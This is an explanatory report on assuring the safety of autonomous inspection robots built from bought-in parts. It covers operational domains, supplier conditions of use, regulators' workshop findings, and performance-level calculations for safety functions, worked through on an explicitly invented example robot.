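# Assuring autonomous robots built from off-the-shelf components in variable operating environments

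## What must be shown about a robot built from bought-in parts

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, decides what to do next and moves without a person directing each action. Such robots inspect railway lines, patrol industrial sites and enter rooms too radioactive for people. Many of the organisations that build them make few of the parts. They buy a wheeled or legged chassis, laser scanners, cameras, a computer, navigation software and sometimes a trained neural network, and they add the brackets, wiring and code that join these into one machine. Safety assurance means giving other people (a regulator, a site owner, the staff who share the floor) good grounds to believe that the finished machine will not injure anyone.

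Even good bought-in parts make a robot harder to assure, because a supplier's safety evidence covers only the conditions in which it was gathered, such as a range of temperatures, a level of dust, or targets of a certain reflectivity. The robot may encounter other conditions, such as rain or a glass wall. Nobody can judge whether a laser scanner is good enough without a written description of where the robot will work, and that description is of little use if it omits the conditions the scanner depends on. Qualifying the parts and defining the limits of the environment therefore have to be done together.

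In *Trust & Safety*, a chapter of Australia's robotics roadmap, Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021) list three kinds of uncertainty a robot must cope with: its actions do not always have the same effect, its sensors give a partial and faulty picture, and it lacks information about its surroundings and how they change. Because this uncertainty affects every component, they call for assurance of the algorithms, software and hardware, and of the integrated robot.

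### The Manchester workshop

On 2 September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies met researchers and engineers at the University of Manchester to discuss autonomous inspection robots. The bodies were the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Environment Agency and the Civil Aviation Authority. CRADLE, a research centre that the university runs with the engineering company Amentum, hosted the meeting. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues published the record of it in January 2025 as *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*.

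The organisers asked what makes the safety of such a robot hard to assure. Two of the recorded answers concern components. The first is that it is challenging to ensure that off-the-shelf parts meet safety standards, particularly because operating environments are variable and uncertain. The second is that the operational domain and its boundaries must be complete and correct, with enough coverage to demonstrate safety throughout the robot's life. Abeywickrama and colleagues grouped the answers by theme to keep the speakers anonymous, so a reader cannot tell whether all six bodies raised a point or only one. The answers are expert opinion, with no experiments or failure counts behind them, and deserve attention mainly because some of these bodies will review integrators' safety cases.

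Participants then worked through four cases, three of which name commercial robots:

- **Rail.** A Clearpath Husky, a four-wheeled ground vehicle with cameras and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), patrols a section of track and looks for landslips and overgrown vegetation. Variants of the case use a rail-mounted robot, the RIIS005, to check the rails, and a four-legged ANYmal to look for cracks in wagon axles.
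- **Nuclear.** An AgileX Scout Mini, a small four-wheel-drive chassis, takes inspection photographs in a room that contains radioactive material. It runs ROS, the Robot Operating System, a widely used open-source framework for robot software.
- **Underwater.** Two robots of no named make inspect the poles of a pier and pinch them with grippers to test their soundness, on batteries that last up to four hours.
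- **Drone.** A DJI Matrice 600 Pro flies between fixed GPS points, finds fires with thermal and depth cameras and sprays them with suppressant.

The rail group made the only direct remark about off-the-shelf equipment in these discussions, saying that robots that use it "require additional responsibility and integration", but did not say whose responsibility that is. Elsewhere, participants warned about owners repurposing robots for tasks beyond their original safety limits, and asked for safety cases that openly state their assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. In the nuclear case, for example, the assumptions are that the robot receives a detailed map of inspection points, its charger is outside the room, and radiation levels inside stay stable once it is at work. If any of these is false, the evidence behind the safety case may no longer apply.

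The makers' documents show how much this responsibility involves. Clearpath Robotics' *Husky A200 Observer User Manual* covers an inspection robot built on the Husky chassis (the rail case may refer to another version). The company intends it for places without glass or clear plastic walls, fast-moving people or vehicles, or drops of more than 150 mm, and with temperatures between −10 and +40 °C. A railway line in service has fast-moving vehicles, so an integrator who used an Observer there would be operating it outside the supplier's conditions, and would have to close the line during inspections or find other evidence to support its use.

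The Observer's manual gives two different slope limits. Its specification table lists a maximum climb of 15 degrees, but its list of intended environments excludes grades above 12%, or just under 7 degrees. An engineer who read only the table could plan routes about twice as steep as the maker, Clearpath Robotics, intends. Clearpath also expects trained staff to watch the robot constantly while it operates. The company does not claim that the robot's safety functions are reliable enough for the risk they are meant to reduce, reasoning that the remaining risk depends on who uses the robot and how.

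### Terms

An *off-the-shelf component*, or bought-in part, is hardware or software that its maker sells to anyone and did not develop for this robot. The Scout Mini chassis is an example. A supplier's claims hold only within the component's *conditions of use*. AgileX Robotics' *Safety Information* limits the chassis to temperatures of −10 to 45 °C and a load of 20 kg, and gives its protection rating as only IP22, which covers dripping water but not spray. It does not list a limit for radiation, so anyone using the chassis as in the nuclear case must get that evidence elsewhere. The chassis also has no function to prevent collisions.

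The *integrator* is the organisation that assembles the parts into a robot and is responsible for its safety. AgileX Robotics explicitly assigns the risk assessment of the complete robot to integrators and end customers. European law is similar. Under the European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a "manufacturer" includes anyone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use, so a factory that assembles a robot for its own yard is that robot's manufacturer. The rules become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), a white paper from Pilz, a supplier of safety equipment.

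A *safety function* is an action that the robot must perform to keep risk acceptable, such as stopping before it reaches a person. It usually requires several parts, such as a sensor to detect the person, a logic unit to process the signal, and an actuator to cut the drive or apply the brake. The European Union reserves the term "safety component" for a part, including software, that its maker sells separately and intends for such a function. A safety-rated laser scanner qualifies, but a 3D LiDAR sold for mapping does not, however good its measurements are.

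Engineers grade a safety function by its PFHD, the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves people unprotected. Two scales divide PFHD into bands. The *performance level* (PL) comes from ISO 13849-1, an international standard for machine controls, and the *safety integrity level* (SIL) comes from IEC 61508 and IEC 62061, its adaptation for machinery. *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a handbook from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), matches the two scales as follows.

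| PFHD, per hour | PL | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | a | no equivalent |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |

SIL 4 exists, but machinery does not use it. A function at PL d fails dangerously less than once in a million hours on average, which is about 114 years of continuous running. The handbook follows the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, but an integrator should work from the newer edition (ISO, 2023).

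To reach the level, the designer needs a PFHD in the right band and must also deal with software errors and what the standard calls systematic failures. Systematic failures are caused by the product's design, manufacture or use, and only a change to one of these can remove them. DGUV gives the example of using a product in the wrong environment, and adds that even the best failure figures are then no help.

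The *operational domain* is the stated set of conditions within which the integrator claims that the robot operates safely. Road-vehicle engineers call it the operational design domain (ODD), and SACE, the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, calls it the operational domain model (ODM). The description of one might begin "a level concrete hall, dry, lit, with adults on foot and no forklifts". The operational domain applies to the whole robot, whereas conditions of use apply to a single part, and confusing the two often causes problems.

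A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. For example, it might include the claim that the robot stops before it touches a person anywhere in the hall, supported in part by brake tests on the hall's own floor. The environment has long been part of the definition. *Defence Standard 00-56*, a British military standard, limits a safety case to "a given application in a given operating environment". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) highlights this restriction in its survey of safety definitions. If the robot is moved to another site, the old safety case, strictly speaking, no longer applies.

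### Parts that fail and parts that fall short

Suppose a robot drives into a closed door. The light detector in its LiDAR may have lost sensitivity with age and failed to pick up the echo from painted steel. Or the LiDAR may have been working perfectly, but the door was glass and the laser pulse went straight through. The collision is the same in both cases, but a broken part calls for different evidence and remedies than a working part used in conditions it was not made for.

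In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers what ISO (2022) calls functional insufficiencies, where the system does what its makers built it to do, but that is not enough. An insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), a study of path-planning software for cars, gives examples of both. An incomplete specification of following distance may let the car drive too close to the one in front. If the front radar's range is too short, the performance is insufficient even if the specification is flawless.

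*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies the division to sensors that measure a vehicle's surroundings. A photodetector that loses sensitivity, or firmware that crashes, counts as a malfunction. Airborne droplets that scatter the beam, dirt on a radar's cover and stray reflections count as outside conditions that expose a performance limit. Some cases are hard to classify. When moisture condenses behind a cracked lens, a hardware fault and an environmental effect together produce the bad reading. A sensor that drifts out of calibration with age may fall under either standard. Both standards are for road vehicles, but the distinction applies to any machine with sensors.

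The reliability figures on a bought-in part's data sheet only cover breakdowns, but a robot can also be unsafe when every part is working as designed. A scanner with a PFHD of 10⁻⁷ will hardly ever break down, yet if its beam passes through a glass partition on the route, it can miss the partition on every lap and still pass every self-test. A second scanner of the same model guards against the first one breaking down but has the same weakness with glass. A sensor that works on another principle would help, as would a change to the site, such as an opaque strip along the partition, or a narrower operational domain that keeps the robot away from the glass.

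Suppliers often disclose such limits. Clearpath Robotics warns that the LiDAR on its Observer may not detect glass. It also warns that the LiDAR may miss slender or pointed objects because the beams spread out, and neighbouring beams are 2 degrees apart vertically. At 3 m, that leaves a gap of 3 × tan 2°, or about 10 cm, which is wide enough for a horizontal pipe to fit between the beams. Whether this is a hazard depends on whether the site has pipes at that height, which an integrator can check there but not in the manual.

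### The example robot

The robot in the following example is invented, and its figures are illustrative. A wheeled inspection robot patrols a storage hall and the open yard behind it at 1.0 m/s, day and night. People work in both places. The hall has a glass partition, and the yard has puddles, a sloping ramp and, in winter, frost. The integrator bought five main parts.

| Part | Its job on the robot | Something on the site that could defeat it |
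|---|---|---|
| Chassis | drives, steers and brakes | a wet ramp, which lengthens the stopping distance |
| Safety-rated laser scanner | triggers the stop when a person comes too close | rain and dirt on the window |
| Ordinary 3D LiDAR | maps the site and finds obstacles | the glass partition |
| ROS 2 navigation software | plans the route | pallets that have moved since the last map |
| Pretrained person detector | recognises people in camera images so that the robot can slow down early | a crouching worker in a rain hood |

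Only the scanner comes with a safety certificate, but each of the five parts has its own conditions of use, and the robot is subject to all of them. Temperature is the simplest example. Suppose the chassis is rated for −10 to 45 °C, the scanner for −10 to 50 °C, the LiDAR for −20 to 60 °C, and the computer that runs the software for 0 to 40 °C. All four are within their limits only from 0 to 40 °C, which is the computer's range. If a yard reaches −8 °C in January, the robot cannot be used there at that temperature, even though the chassis, scanner and LiDAR are still within their limits. The integrator can keep the robot indoors on frosty nights, heat the computer's enclosure, or buy a computer rated for lower temperatures.

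The overlap of the data sheets is only a first estimate, because parts change one another's operating conditions. The enclosure heater and the computer at full load both warm the parts beside them, so on a July afternoon at 35 °C the air around the computer may be well above 40 °C. The relevant temperature for each part is the one at its mounting point, which no supplier can have measured because the robot did not exist when the supplier ran its tests.

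The integrator first describes where and when the robot may operate (its operational domain), then traces each safety function through the parts that carry it out. It checks what each part's certificate covers, and must find other grounds for accepting uncertified parts and learned models such as the person detector. It then shows that the description of the domain is complete and that tests have covered the domain. It places a *safety monitor* around parts that remain unproven. This is a simple, separately assured part that overrides the robot when it is about to break a safety rule; the nuclear case in Manchester had one, and Safe-ROS is a published design for one. The robot must detect the edge of its domain and reach a *minimum-risk state* there, which is not always a standstill. The integrator must keep all of these claims true through every new part, software update and change of site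 until the robot is taken out of service.

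## Describing where and when the robot may operate

The first stage of the York guidance, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), has four activities. The integrator defines what the robot will do by itself, describes the domain in which it will do it, works out the scenarios that can arise there, and writes an argument to convince a reviewer that these descriptions are good enough to support a safety case.

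### From capabilities to an argument

The integrator lists the robot's autonomous capabilities first, because the robot's job determines which features of a site matter. In one of SACE's examples, an office robot delivers small packages by itself but relies on a person to load them. If a person has to watch the robot and step in, the integrator also records where the robot's responsibility ends and the person's begins. For the invented inspection robot, the listed capabilities might be driving the patrol route, slowing and stopping for people, taking readings, and returning to its charger. It does not open doors or push obstacles aside, so site staff have to open any closed door on the route.

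The domain model then records the assumptions about when, where and under what conditions the robot will do these things. Integrators make such assumptions anyway, often without noticing, and the model is meant to make them explicit. *Defining the operating environment*, a separate guidance page from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, the York centre behind SACE, adds that the description has to stay correct for as long as the robot is in use.

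Hawkins and colleagues distinguish an operating scenario, which is a sequence of events within the domain, from a scene, which is a snapshot. A corridor with office furniture, artificial light and a robot in it is a scene. It becomes a scenario when the robot and a member of staff approach the same right-angled corner from opposite sides. A domain model that lists "corridors" and "people" includes both elements of this possible collision, but an engineer reading the list could easily miss the risk.

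The integrator has to validate both descriptions and record the results in writing. Validating the domain model means checking its scope and level of detail. For the scenarios, Hawkins and colleagues suggest a review by experienced people from several backgrounds, simulations so that the reviewers all picture the same events, and a comparison with data from robots already in service. They accept that nobody can list every scenario in an open environment such as a city street. Any overlooked scenario inside the domain is dangerous because the robot may meet it without any safety measure in place.

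The argument's top claim is that the operating context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation. It is supported by one claim about the domain model and another about the scenarios. The domain model claim is supported in turn by two claims, that the model includes every element that could affect safety and that it describes each element in enough detail. The claim about detail is made separately for each element, so the example robot's safety case would include a claim about the glass partition that a reviewer could reject without rejecting the others. The claim that no element is missing is harder to support. Its evidence is the validation report, which is largely the judgement of the people who did the validation. Stronger tests of completeness come later in the safety case.

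### How much detail to include

Two of SACE's examples show how a description can be too coarse. An office robot's domain model might list "walls" and "doors", but a LiDAR may not detect translucent ones, so the model must also specify their material. The model for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area lists "people", but children and adults differ in ways that affect safety, so the model should list them separately. Neither refinement is right for every robot. For example, if a site admits only adults, including children in the model only adds the duty to show that they cannot get in.

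Too much detail is also a problem, because each added parameter multiplies the number of combinations. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the British Department for Transport on low-speed driverless vehicles, gives the example of a scenario described by 20 parameters that can each take 10 values. A simulator running a million combinations per second would need about three million years to cover all 10²⁰. Engineers can sample the combinations cleverly, but HORIBA MIRA warns against assuming that this can cut the number by a factor of billions without losing coverage. Even a model with only ten attributes has 59,049 combinations if each attribute takes three values, and nearly ten million if each takes five.

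Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, recommend starting with a minimal description of the robot's surroundings and adding detail only when a safety analysis shows that it is needed. They reject cataloguing every object with its size, texture and colour, partly because this would push engineers to build detection abilities that the robot may never need. Their first model of an office delivery robot's surroundings contained little more than rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift, with walls, floors and doors in the rooms. It ruled out stairways and toilets as operating areas and assumed that the robot would run for part of a working day.

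Their safety analysis then identified objects that the available sensors might not detect reliably. Once they had chosen sensors, they added three such objects to the model: a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container. They also added values for the brightness, colour temperature and angle of the light. They then tested the sensors on the three objects in a laboratory, under varied lighting. No single sensor detected all three objects under all lighting conditions. The results showed which sensors must be working when there is no light, and which combinations of faults and lighting would put the robot outside its domain.

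Osborne and Hawkins's method is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin because they tried it on only one application and built the models by hand. It suits off-the-shelf components well because the choice of component largely determines which details of the environment matter. For example, a door's material matters to a robot that navigates by LiDAR because glass can be a problem for the sensor. Glass would be less of a problem for ultrasonic sensors, but the model would need to include curtains and other soft surfaces that absorb sound.

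### Borrowing a structure from road vehicles

Starting from a published taxonomy, or list of categories, helps engineers avoid leaving out relevant operating conditions. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides one for automated road vehicles. It has three top-level groups: scenery, which covers everything that stays in place; environmental conditions, such as temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles and light; and dynamic elements, which are the people and things that move. An earlier British specification, BSI PAS 1883, uses the same three groups.

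HORIBA MIRA found the British list, PAS 1883, useful mainly as a checklist, especially for weather conditions that engineers might not think of in a group discussion. It criticised the list for grouping traffic cones and other temporary structures with scenery, although they change during the vehicle's life and testers have to vary them. It also objected to grouping wireless connectivity with weather, because an operator can design a radio network but can't control the weather, and to the lack of an explicit place for the actual route. ISO 34503 groups temporary structures and wireless connectivity in the same way. HORIBA MIRA's own outline has separate headings for the specific location, the road, traffic infrastructure, temporary infrastructure, dynamic elements, the environment and digital information.

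Much of the road vocabulary, such as lanes, junctions and roundabouts, is of no use in a storage hall, and it lacks some things that matter to a robot. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, treats driving as a reference for robotics but not a template, because robots handle objects with uncertain properties, their contact with things keeps changing, and stopping is not always safe. Shipping has already adapted the road approach. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), Rødseth and colleagues drew up an "operational envelope" for autonomous ships that also covers the human operators' abilities and the fallbacks.

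An integrator of ground robots can adapt it too, and should add at least five subjects. The weight and height of the *payload* matter because they affect how far the robot rolls before it stops and how easily it tips. *Tools* such as a gripper or a camera mast change the robot's outline and may block a sensor's view. The *floor* needs finer description than a road does, because a cable cover that a car would drive over easily can stop a small wheel. *Contact* needs limits on what the robot may touch and how hard, and the pier robots in the Manchester cases have contact as their entire task. *Human proximity* covers how close people come, in what posture, and whether they know the robot. People routinely come within half a metre of a robot in a hall where they share the aisles, whereas a pedestrian that close to a moving car is an emergency.

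Engineers disagree about whether a description of the robot's surroundings should include properties of the robot itself, such as its payload and tools. ISO lists the vehicle among the dynamic elements. HORIBA MIRA objects to this and keeps a separate "minimum equipment list" of the parts that must be working before the vehicle may operate. The integrator can choose either arrangement, provided that the safety claim covers both the surroundings and the robot, for example by specifying the hall, the load and the parts that must be working.

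### The domain designed for and the actual site

The site where a robot is deployed may not match the conditions its designers had in mind, so HORIBA MIRA asks for two documents. The *operational design domain* records the conditions the designers intended, and the *target operating domain* describes the actual site, down to map coordinates. In its example, the designers of a vehicle allow for roundabouts with a radius between 4 and 25 m. If the roundabouts on the route measure 4 to 15 m, they fall within the design range, and the larger sizes are irrelevant to that deployment. If a survey of the route finds one of 3.8 m, the design or the route has to change.

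ISO 34503 makes the same distinction but is confusing about which domain is larger. ISO writes that the target domain will often contain more than the design domain, and a few lines later that the design domain should generally contain the target domain. The first statement is best read as describing what tends to happen, and the second as describing what a safe deployment needs. Where the target domain extends beyond the design domain, the standard calls for measures to deal with the extra risk. The terminology can also confuse readers, because *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) uses "operational domain" for the surroundings in general and "operational design domain" for the part of them in which the vehicle is safe.

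HORIBA MIRA also argues that most whole-vehicle testing should use the actual route or a validated copy of it, such as a simulation. One reason is that small differences between similar places, such as an object that reflects radar unusually, can disrupt an automated system. The other is that a particular route has far fewer layouts to test. If five features of a route, such as width and gradient, can each take ten values, a test programme for any possible route has 100,000 layouts to consider, while one for a particular route with 40 distinct places has 40.

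A significant minority of those whom HORIBA MIRA consulted saw no need for a second document, and some wanted vehicles that a regulator could approve once and an operator could use anywhere. An integrator who hopes to sell the same robot to thirty factories would want this too. HORIBA MIRA's compromise is to reuse whatever work does not depend on the place, such as the analysis of electronic faults, and to repeat the rest. Repeating that work seems reasonable for an inspection robot, since its site is usually small and has an owner who can let the integrator in to measure it.

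A survey made only in summer misses winter weather and winter clothing, as HORIBA MIRA points out, and clothing could make a real difference to the example robot's person detector. Suppose the robot's designers allow for ramps of up to 5 degrees, and the drawings of the yard show a ramp of 4 degrees. But on a visit, the integrator finds a short lip of 7 degrees where a contractor has relaid the concrete round a drain. That spot is outside the domain, so the options are to grind down the lip, move the route or find evidence that the robot can cope with it.

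### The example robot's domain

The table below gives a first version of the example robot's operational domain. The values are illustrative, and none comes from a published test or a real data sheet.

| Element | Attribute | Limit | Part that the limit protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | friction against the robot's tyres | coefficient at least 0.2 on the level and 0.4 on the ramp | chassis (brakes) |
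| Ramp | steepest slope over any half metre | at most 5 degrees | chassis (brakes) |
| Puddles | depth | at most 10 mm | chassis (motors and wiring) |
| Air beside the computer | temperature | 0 to 40 °C | computer |
| Light on the route | illuminance at ground level | at least 20 lux | person detector |
| Glass partition | opaque strip at the height of each sensor's beams | no gaps within 3 m of the route | laser scanner and 3D LiDAR |
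| Rain, spray and dust | film on the scanner's window | below the scanner's own warning level | laser scanner |
| People | age and posture | adults, standing or crouching, at least 0.8 m high | person detector |
| Forklifts | presence | none in the hall or yard during a patrol | laser scanner, whose flat beam can pass under raised forks |
| Stored pallets | clear width of the aisle | at least 1.5 m | navigation software |

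The operating times and payload limit go beside the table. Osborne and Hawkins expect every domain model to state when the robot may run, for how long, and any zones it must not enter. The example robot may patrol at any hour except in the loading bay, which it may never enter. Each patrol may last up to 90 minutes, and the robot may carry up to, say, 8 kg of inspection equipment.

The last column gives the reason for each limit, so the integrator knows which row to reconsider when it buys, for example, a camera that works in the dark. Shakeri makes the more general point that any change to a vehicle's sensors changes its design domain.

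His formal treatment also helps to show how wide the robot's domain can be. He writes a domain as a set of statements, each comparing one attribute with a value. In his example, a system must be on a motorway, have no pedestrians around it and travel at no more than 60 km/h. It is inside its domain only when all three statements are true.

A part's conditions of use are a list of the same kind, so the overlap already worked out for temperature extends to every other condition. Let C₁ be the set of conditions in which the supplier's claim for the first part holds, C₂ the set for the second part, and so on up to Cₙ. If the robot's safety relies on all n parts, its domain D has to lie within their overlap:

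D ⊆ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Suppose D contained a condition outside C₂. The integrator would then be claiming that the robot is safe in that condition without evidence that a part it relies on works there. New tests of that part can enlarge C₂, but making the other parts stronger cannot. For example, if the supplier approves the laser scanner only for indoor use, the domain cannot include the yard, even if the chassis is weatherproof.

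The components that the safety claim relies on can change with the robot's speed. The laser scanner works in total darkness, and only the person detector needs 20 lux. If the integrator slows the robot to 0.3 m/s whenever the light is poor, and can show that the scanner alone keeps people safe at this speed, the safety claim doesn't rely on the detector in the dark. The domain can then include unlit areas at the lower speed.

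The overlap is still only an upper limit, partly because of heat from neighbouring parts. More generally, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes how components that engineers have verified individually can still make an untrustworthy robot if their assumptions or interfaces clash.

### Common faults in the description

A frequent fault in operating limits is that nobody on the site can measure them. A shift supervisor cannot use "light rain", "good visibility" or "normal lighting" to decide whether to send the robot out. Limits from data sheets can have the same problem. A supplier may state a LiDAR's range for a target that reflects 10% of the light, but no supervisor can measure how much infrared light a visitor's coat reflects. The integrator could instead test a particular vest with the LiDAR and require everyone in the yard to wear it.

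Osborne and Hawkins advise integrators to monitor the effect that directly causes harm rather than its distant cause. Rain can cover a robot's lenses and make floors slippery, so the integrator should monitor lens obstruction and floor friction. This also detects a spilt bucket of water in a dry hall, which a rain gauge would miss. The table therefore has rows for friction and for the film on the scanner's window, but none for rainfall. Osborne and Hawkins consider existing friction monitoring reliable, but a small robot without such a device will need a substitute, such as a pull test on the wet floor during the survey and a rule that closes the ramp when it is wet.

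Other descriptions treat each limit separately and miss the combinations. Braking on a ramp is a good example. A robot that slides to a halt with its wheels locked travels a distance

d = v² / (2g(μ cos θ − sin θ))

where v is its speed, g is 9.81 m/s², μ is the friction coefficient and θ is the downhill slope. The results for the example robot at 1.0 m/s, leaving out the time it takes to react, are as follows.

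| | Level ground | 5-degree ramp, downhill |
|---|---|---|
| Dry (μ = 0.4) | 0.13 m | 0.16 m |
| Wet (μ = 0.2) | 0.25 m | 0.45 m |

The slope alone adds 3 or 4 cm to the dry stopping distance and the water alone adds about 13 cm, but together they add more than 30 cm. An integrator who tested the robot on the wet hall floor and on the dry ramp would get good results in both tests and miss this combined effect. At the same wet friction, the robot would not stop on any slope steeper than about 11 degrees. The friction row in the table therefore has a stricter limit for the ramp.

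Combinations can also include broken parts. Osborne and Hawkins describe a robot that copes with light of 11 lux or less because it has an infrared camera and its route has lamps. If both fail at the same time in such light, the robot is effectively blind. Conditional limits deal with many of these cases. HORIBA MIRA quotes an example from the British testing organisation Zenzic, in which a trial vehicle may travel at 70 mph on a dry day but only 40 mph in rain.

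When engineers describe an operating environment from a desk, the omissions that are hardest to notice are things unrelated to the robot's job. Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, call encounters with such things non-mission interactions. Their example is a robot waiter. Its designers will think about customers, tables and drinks, but a café may also contain holes in the floor, children who are not ordering anything, pets and guide dogs. Engineers of ordinary machines can often ignore such things because a human operator deals with them or a fence keeps them away, but an autonomous robot may have neither an operator nor a fence.

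Published hazard analyses have omitted hazards from things in the environment that are unrelated to the robot's task. In *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (2014), Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues looked at earlier studies of service robots, including a walking aid that can drive itself across a room to its user. The published analysis of the walking aid listed no such hazards. Dogramadzi and colleagues suggest that researchers could overlook these hazards because they had removed most of them from the mock homes where they tested personal robots.

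HORIBA MIRA proposes a rule to stop integrators from excluding objects from the domain just because they are difficult to handle. The domain must include any object that the vehicle can foreseeably meet and might have to brake or swerve at once to avoid. On a university campus, this includes electric scooters. Heavy rain can be left out because the vehicle has time to stop in a controlled way. Developers can also leave out an object if encounters with it are rare enough, but they need evidence of that.

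By this rule, two rows of the example robot's table are not yet safe to rely on. A child could run in front of the robot, or a forklift could cross its path because the driver does not know about the patrol. The integrator may leave both out of the domain only if it can show that the locked gate and the forklift schedule keep them away. If the gate is open every Friday for deliveries, children belong in the domain, and the integrator needs evidence that the person detector can recognise them.

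## Tracing each safety function through the parts

The sensor, logic unit and actuator behind a safety function perform three steps, which engineers call detection, evaluation and reaction. Siemens' product guide *Functional safety of machines and plants* gives typical examples. Sensors such as emergency-stop buttons and position switches handle detection. A safety relay or controller evaluates the signal and reliably triggers a response. The reaction is to shut down the hazard, often with contactors, which are heavy-duty switches that cut the power to a motor.

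Before choosing parts, the integrator writes down what the function must do. The German handbook *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), which updates the DGUV's earlier handbook to the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, lists what to record. This includes the triggering event, the exact reaction, the required performance level, the time allowed, the response to a fault in the function itself and the conditions for restarting. For the example robot, an entry might begin "When the scanner detects a person in its protective field, the robot brakes to a standstill within 1.2 seconds". Hauke and colleagues warn that an error at this stage, such as a wrong response time, can create hazards that nobody has considered.

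The integrator also has to decide where the chain ends. According to Hauke and colleagues, it normally runs from the point where the safety signal arises to the output of the device that switches the power. The motors aren't part of the chain if the machine is harmless without power. The machine needs extra protection, such as a mechanical brake, if an outside force can still move it. On the hall's level floor, the example robot stays where it is once it has stopped and its motors are off. On the ramp, gravity could roll it into someone, so the chain there must include holding brakes.

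The person detector triggers the early slowdown, which is a separate safety function with its own detection, evaluation and reaction. The detector is therefore not part of this chain.

### How reliable the chain must be

Under ISO 13849-1, the required performance level (PL) depends on the severity of the possible injury, people's exposure to the hazard and their chance of avoiding it. In the handbook's version, an injury is serious if it is usually irreversible, and exposure is frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes. A serious injury with frequent exposure requires PL e if people can hardly avoid the hazard and PL d if they can avoid it.

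Hauke and colleagues give 1,000 mm/s as the speed above which people have too little time to escape, which is enough on its own to treat the hazard as hardly avoidable. The example robot, at 1.0 m/s, is right at that limit, so PL d is defensible if people can see it coming and have room to step aside.

For this assessment, the integrator must use the speed that the chassis can physically reach, because the controls that normally limit it could fail. If the chassis can reach 1.5 m/s and only the navigation software holds it to 1.0 m/s, the stop needs PL e. The integrator could choose lower gearing or add an independent safety function that limits the speed. Hauke and colleagues allow the integrator to treat such a function as effective. The example robot's gearing limits it to 1.0 m/s, so its target is PL d.

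### Adding up the failure rates

If the parts form a series, a dangerous failure of any one of them defeats the function. The integrator therefore adds their average hourly rates of dangerous failure:

PFHD (total) = PFHD₁ + PFHD₂ + … + PFHDₙ

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop. The design has the following figures under ISO 13849-1.

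| Step | Parts | PFHD, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | emergency-stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | safety controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | two monitored contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 7.36 × 10⁻⁹ |

The total corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or 15,500 years. It is below the PL e band, but PL e is the highest level, so the chain is rated PL e. About two-thirds of the total comes from the controller and its modules, so better contactors would hardly reduce it.

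These figures depend on the method of calculation as well as on the hardware. Under IEC 62061, the same two contactors have a PFHD of 7.30 × 10⁻⁹, about five times higher, and the total rises to 1.24 × 10⁻⁸, though the chain still reaches SIL 3. The contactors' figure also depends on how often they switch, because they wear out with use. Doubling the number of stops per day halves their expected time to a dangerous failure. A scanner in a busy hall may trigger dozens of stops per shift, while an emergency-stop button may go unused for months, so an integrator cannot simply copy the contactor figure from an emergency-stop calculation.

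The rates alone do not determine the chain's performance level. Hauke and colleagues explain that it also cannot exceed the lowest level of any subsystem, because PFHD does not account for software quality or protection against systematic failures. The example robot's chassis comes with ordinary motor drives that have no failure data, so the chain's total PFHD cannot be calculated. Suppose the integrator adds a safety controller, replaces the two motor drives with certified ones that monitor the braking, and fits two certified holding brakes. The figures below are illustrative.

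| Step | Part | PFHD, per hour | PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | laser scanner | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ | d |
| Evaluation | safety controller | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | e |
| Reaction | two motor drives | 2 × 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ | e |
| Reaction, on the ramp only | two holding brakes | 2 × 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | d |

The sum includes both drives because the robot will swerve if only one side brakes. In the hall, the sum without the holding brakes is 9.3 × 10⁻⁸, which is in the PL e band, but the function reaches only PL d because the scanner is certified only to PL d. On the ramp, the holding brakes raise the sum to 2.93 × 10⁻⁷, so the sum and the scanner's certification both give PL d. If the integrator chose cheaper PL c brakes, the stop on the ramp would drop to PL c, below the target.

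If a supplier gives a performance level but no PFHD, ISO 13849-1 allows a rough estimate based on the number of subsystems at the lowest level. A chain with up to three subsystems at PL d stays at PL d, but a fourth lowers it to PL c. The scanner and the two brakes already give the example robot three such subsystems on the ramp.

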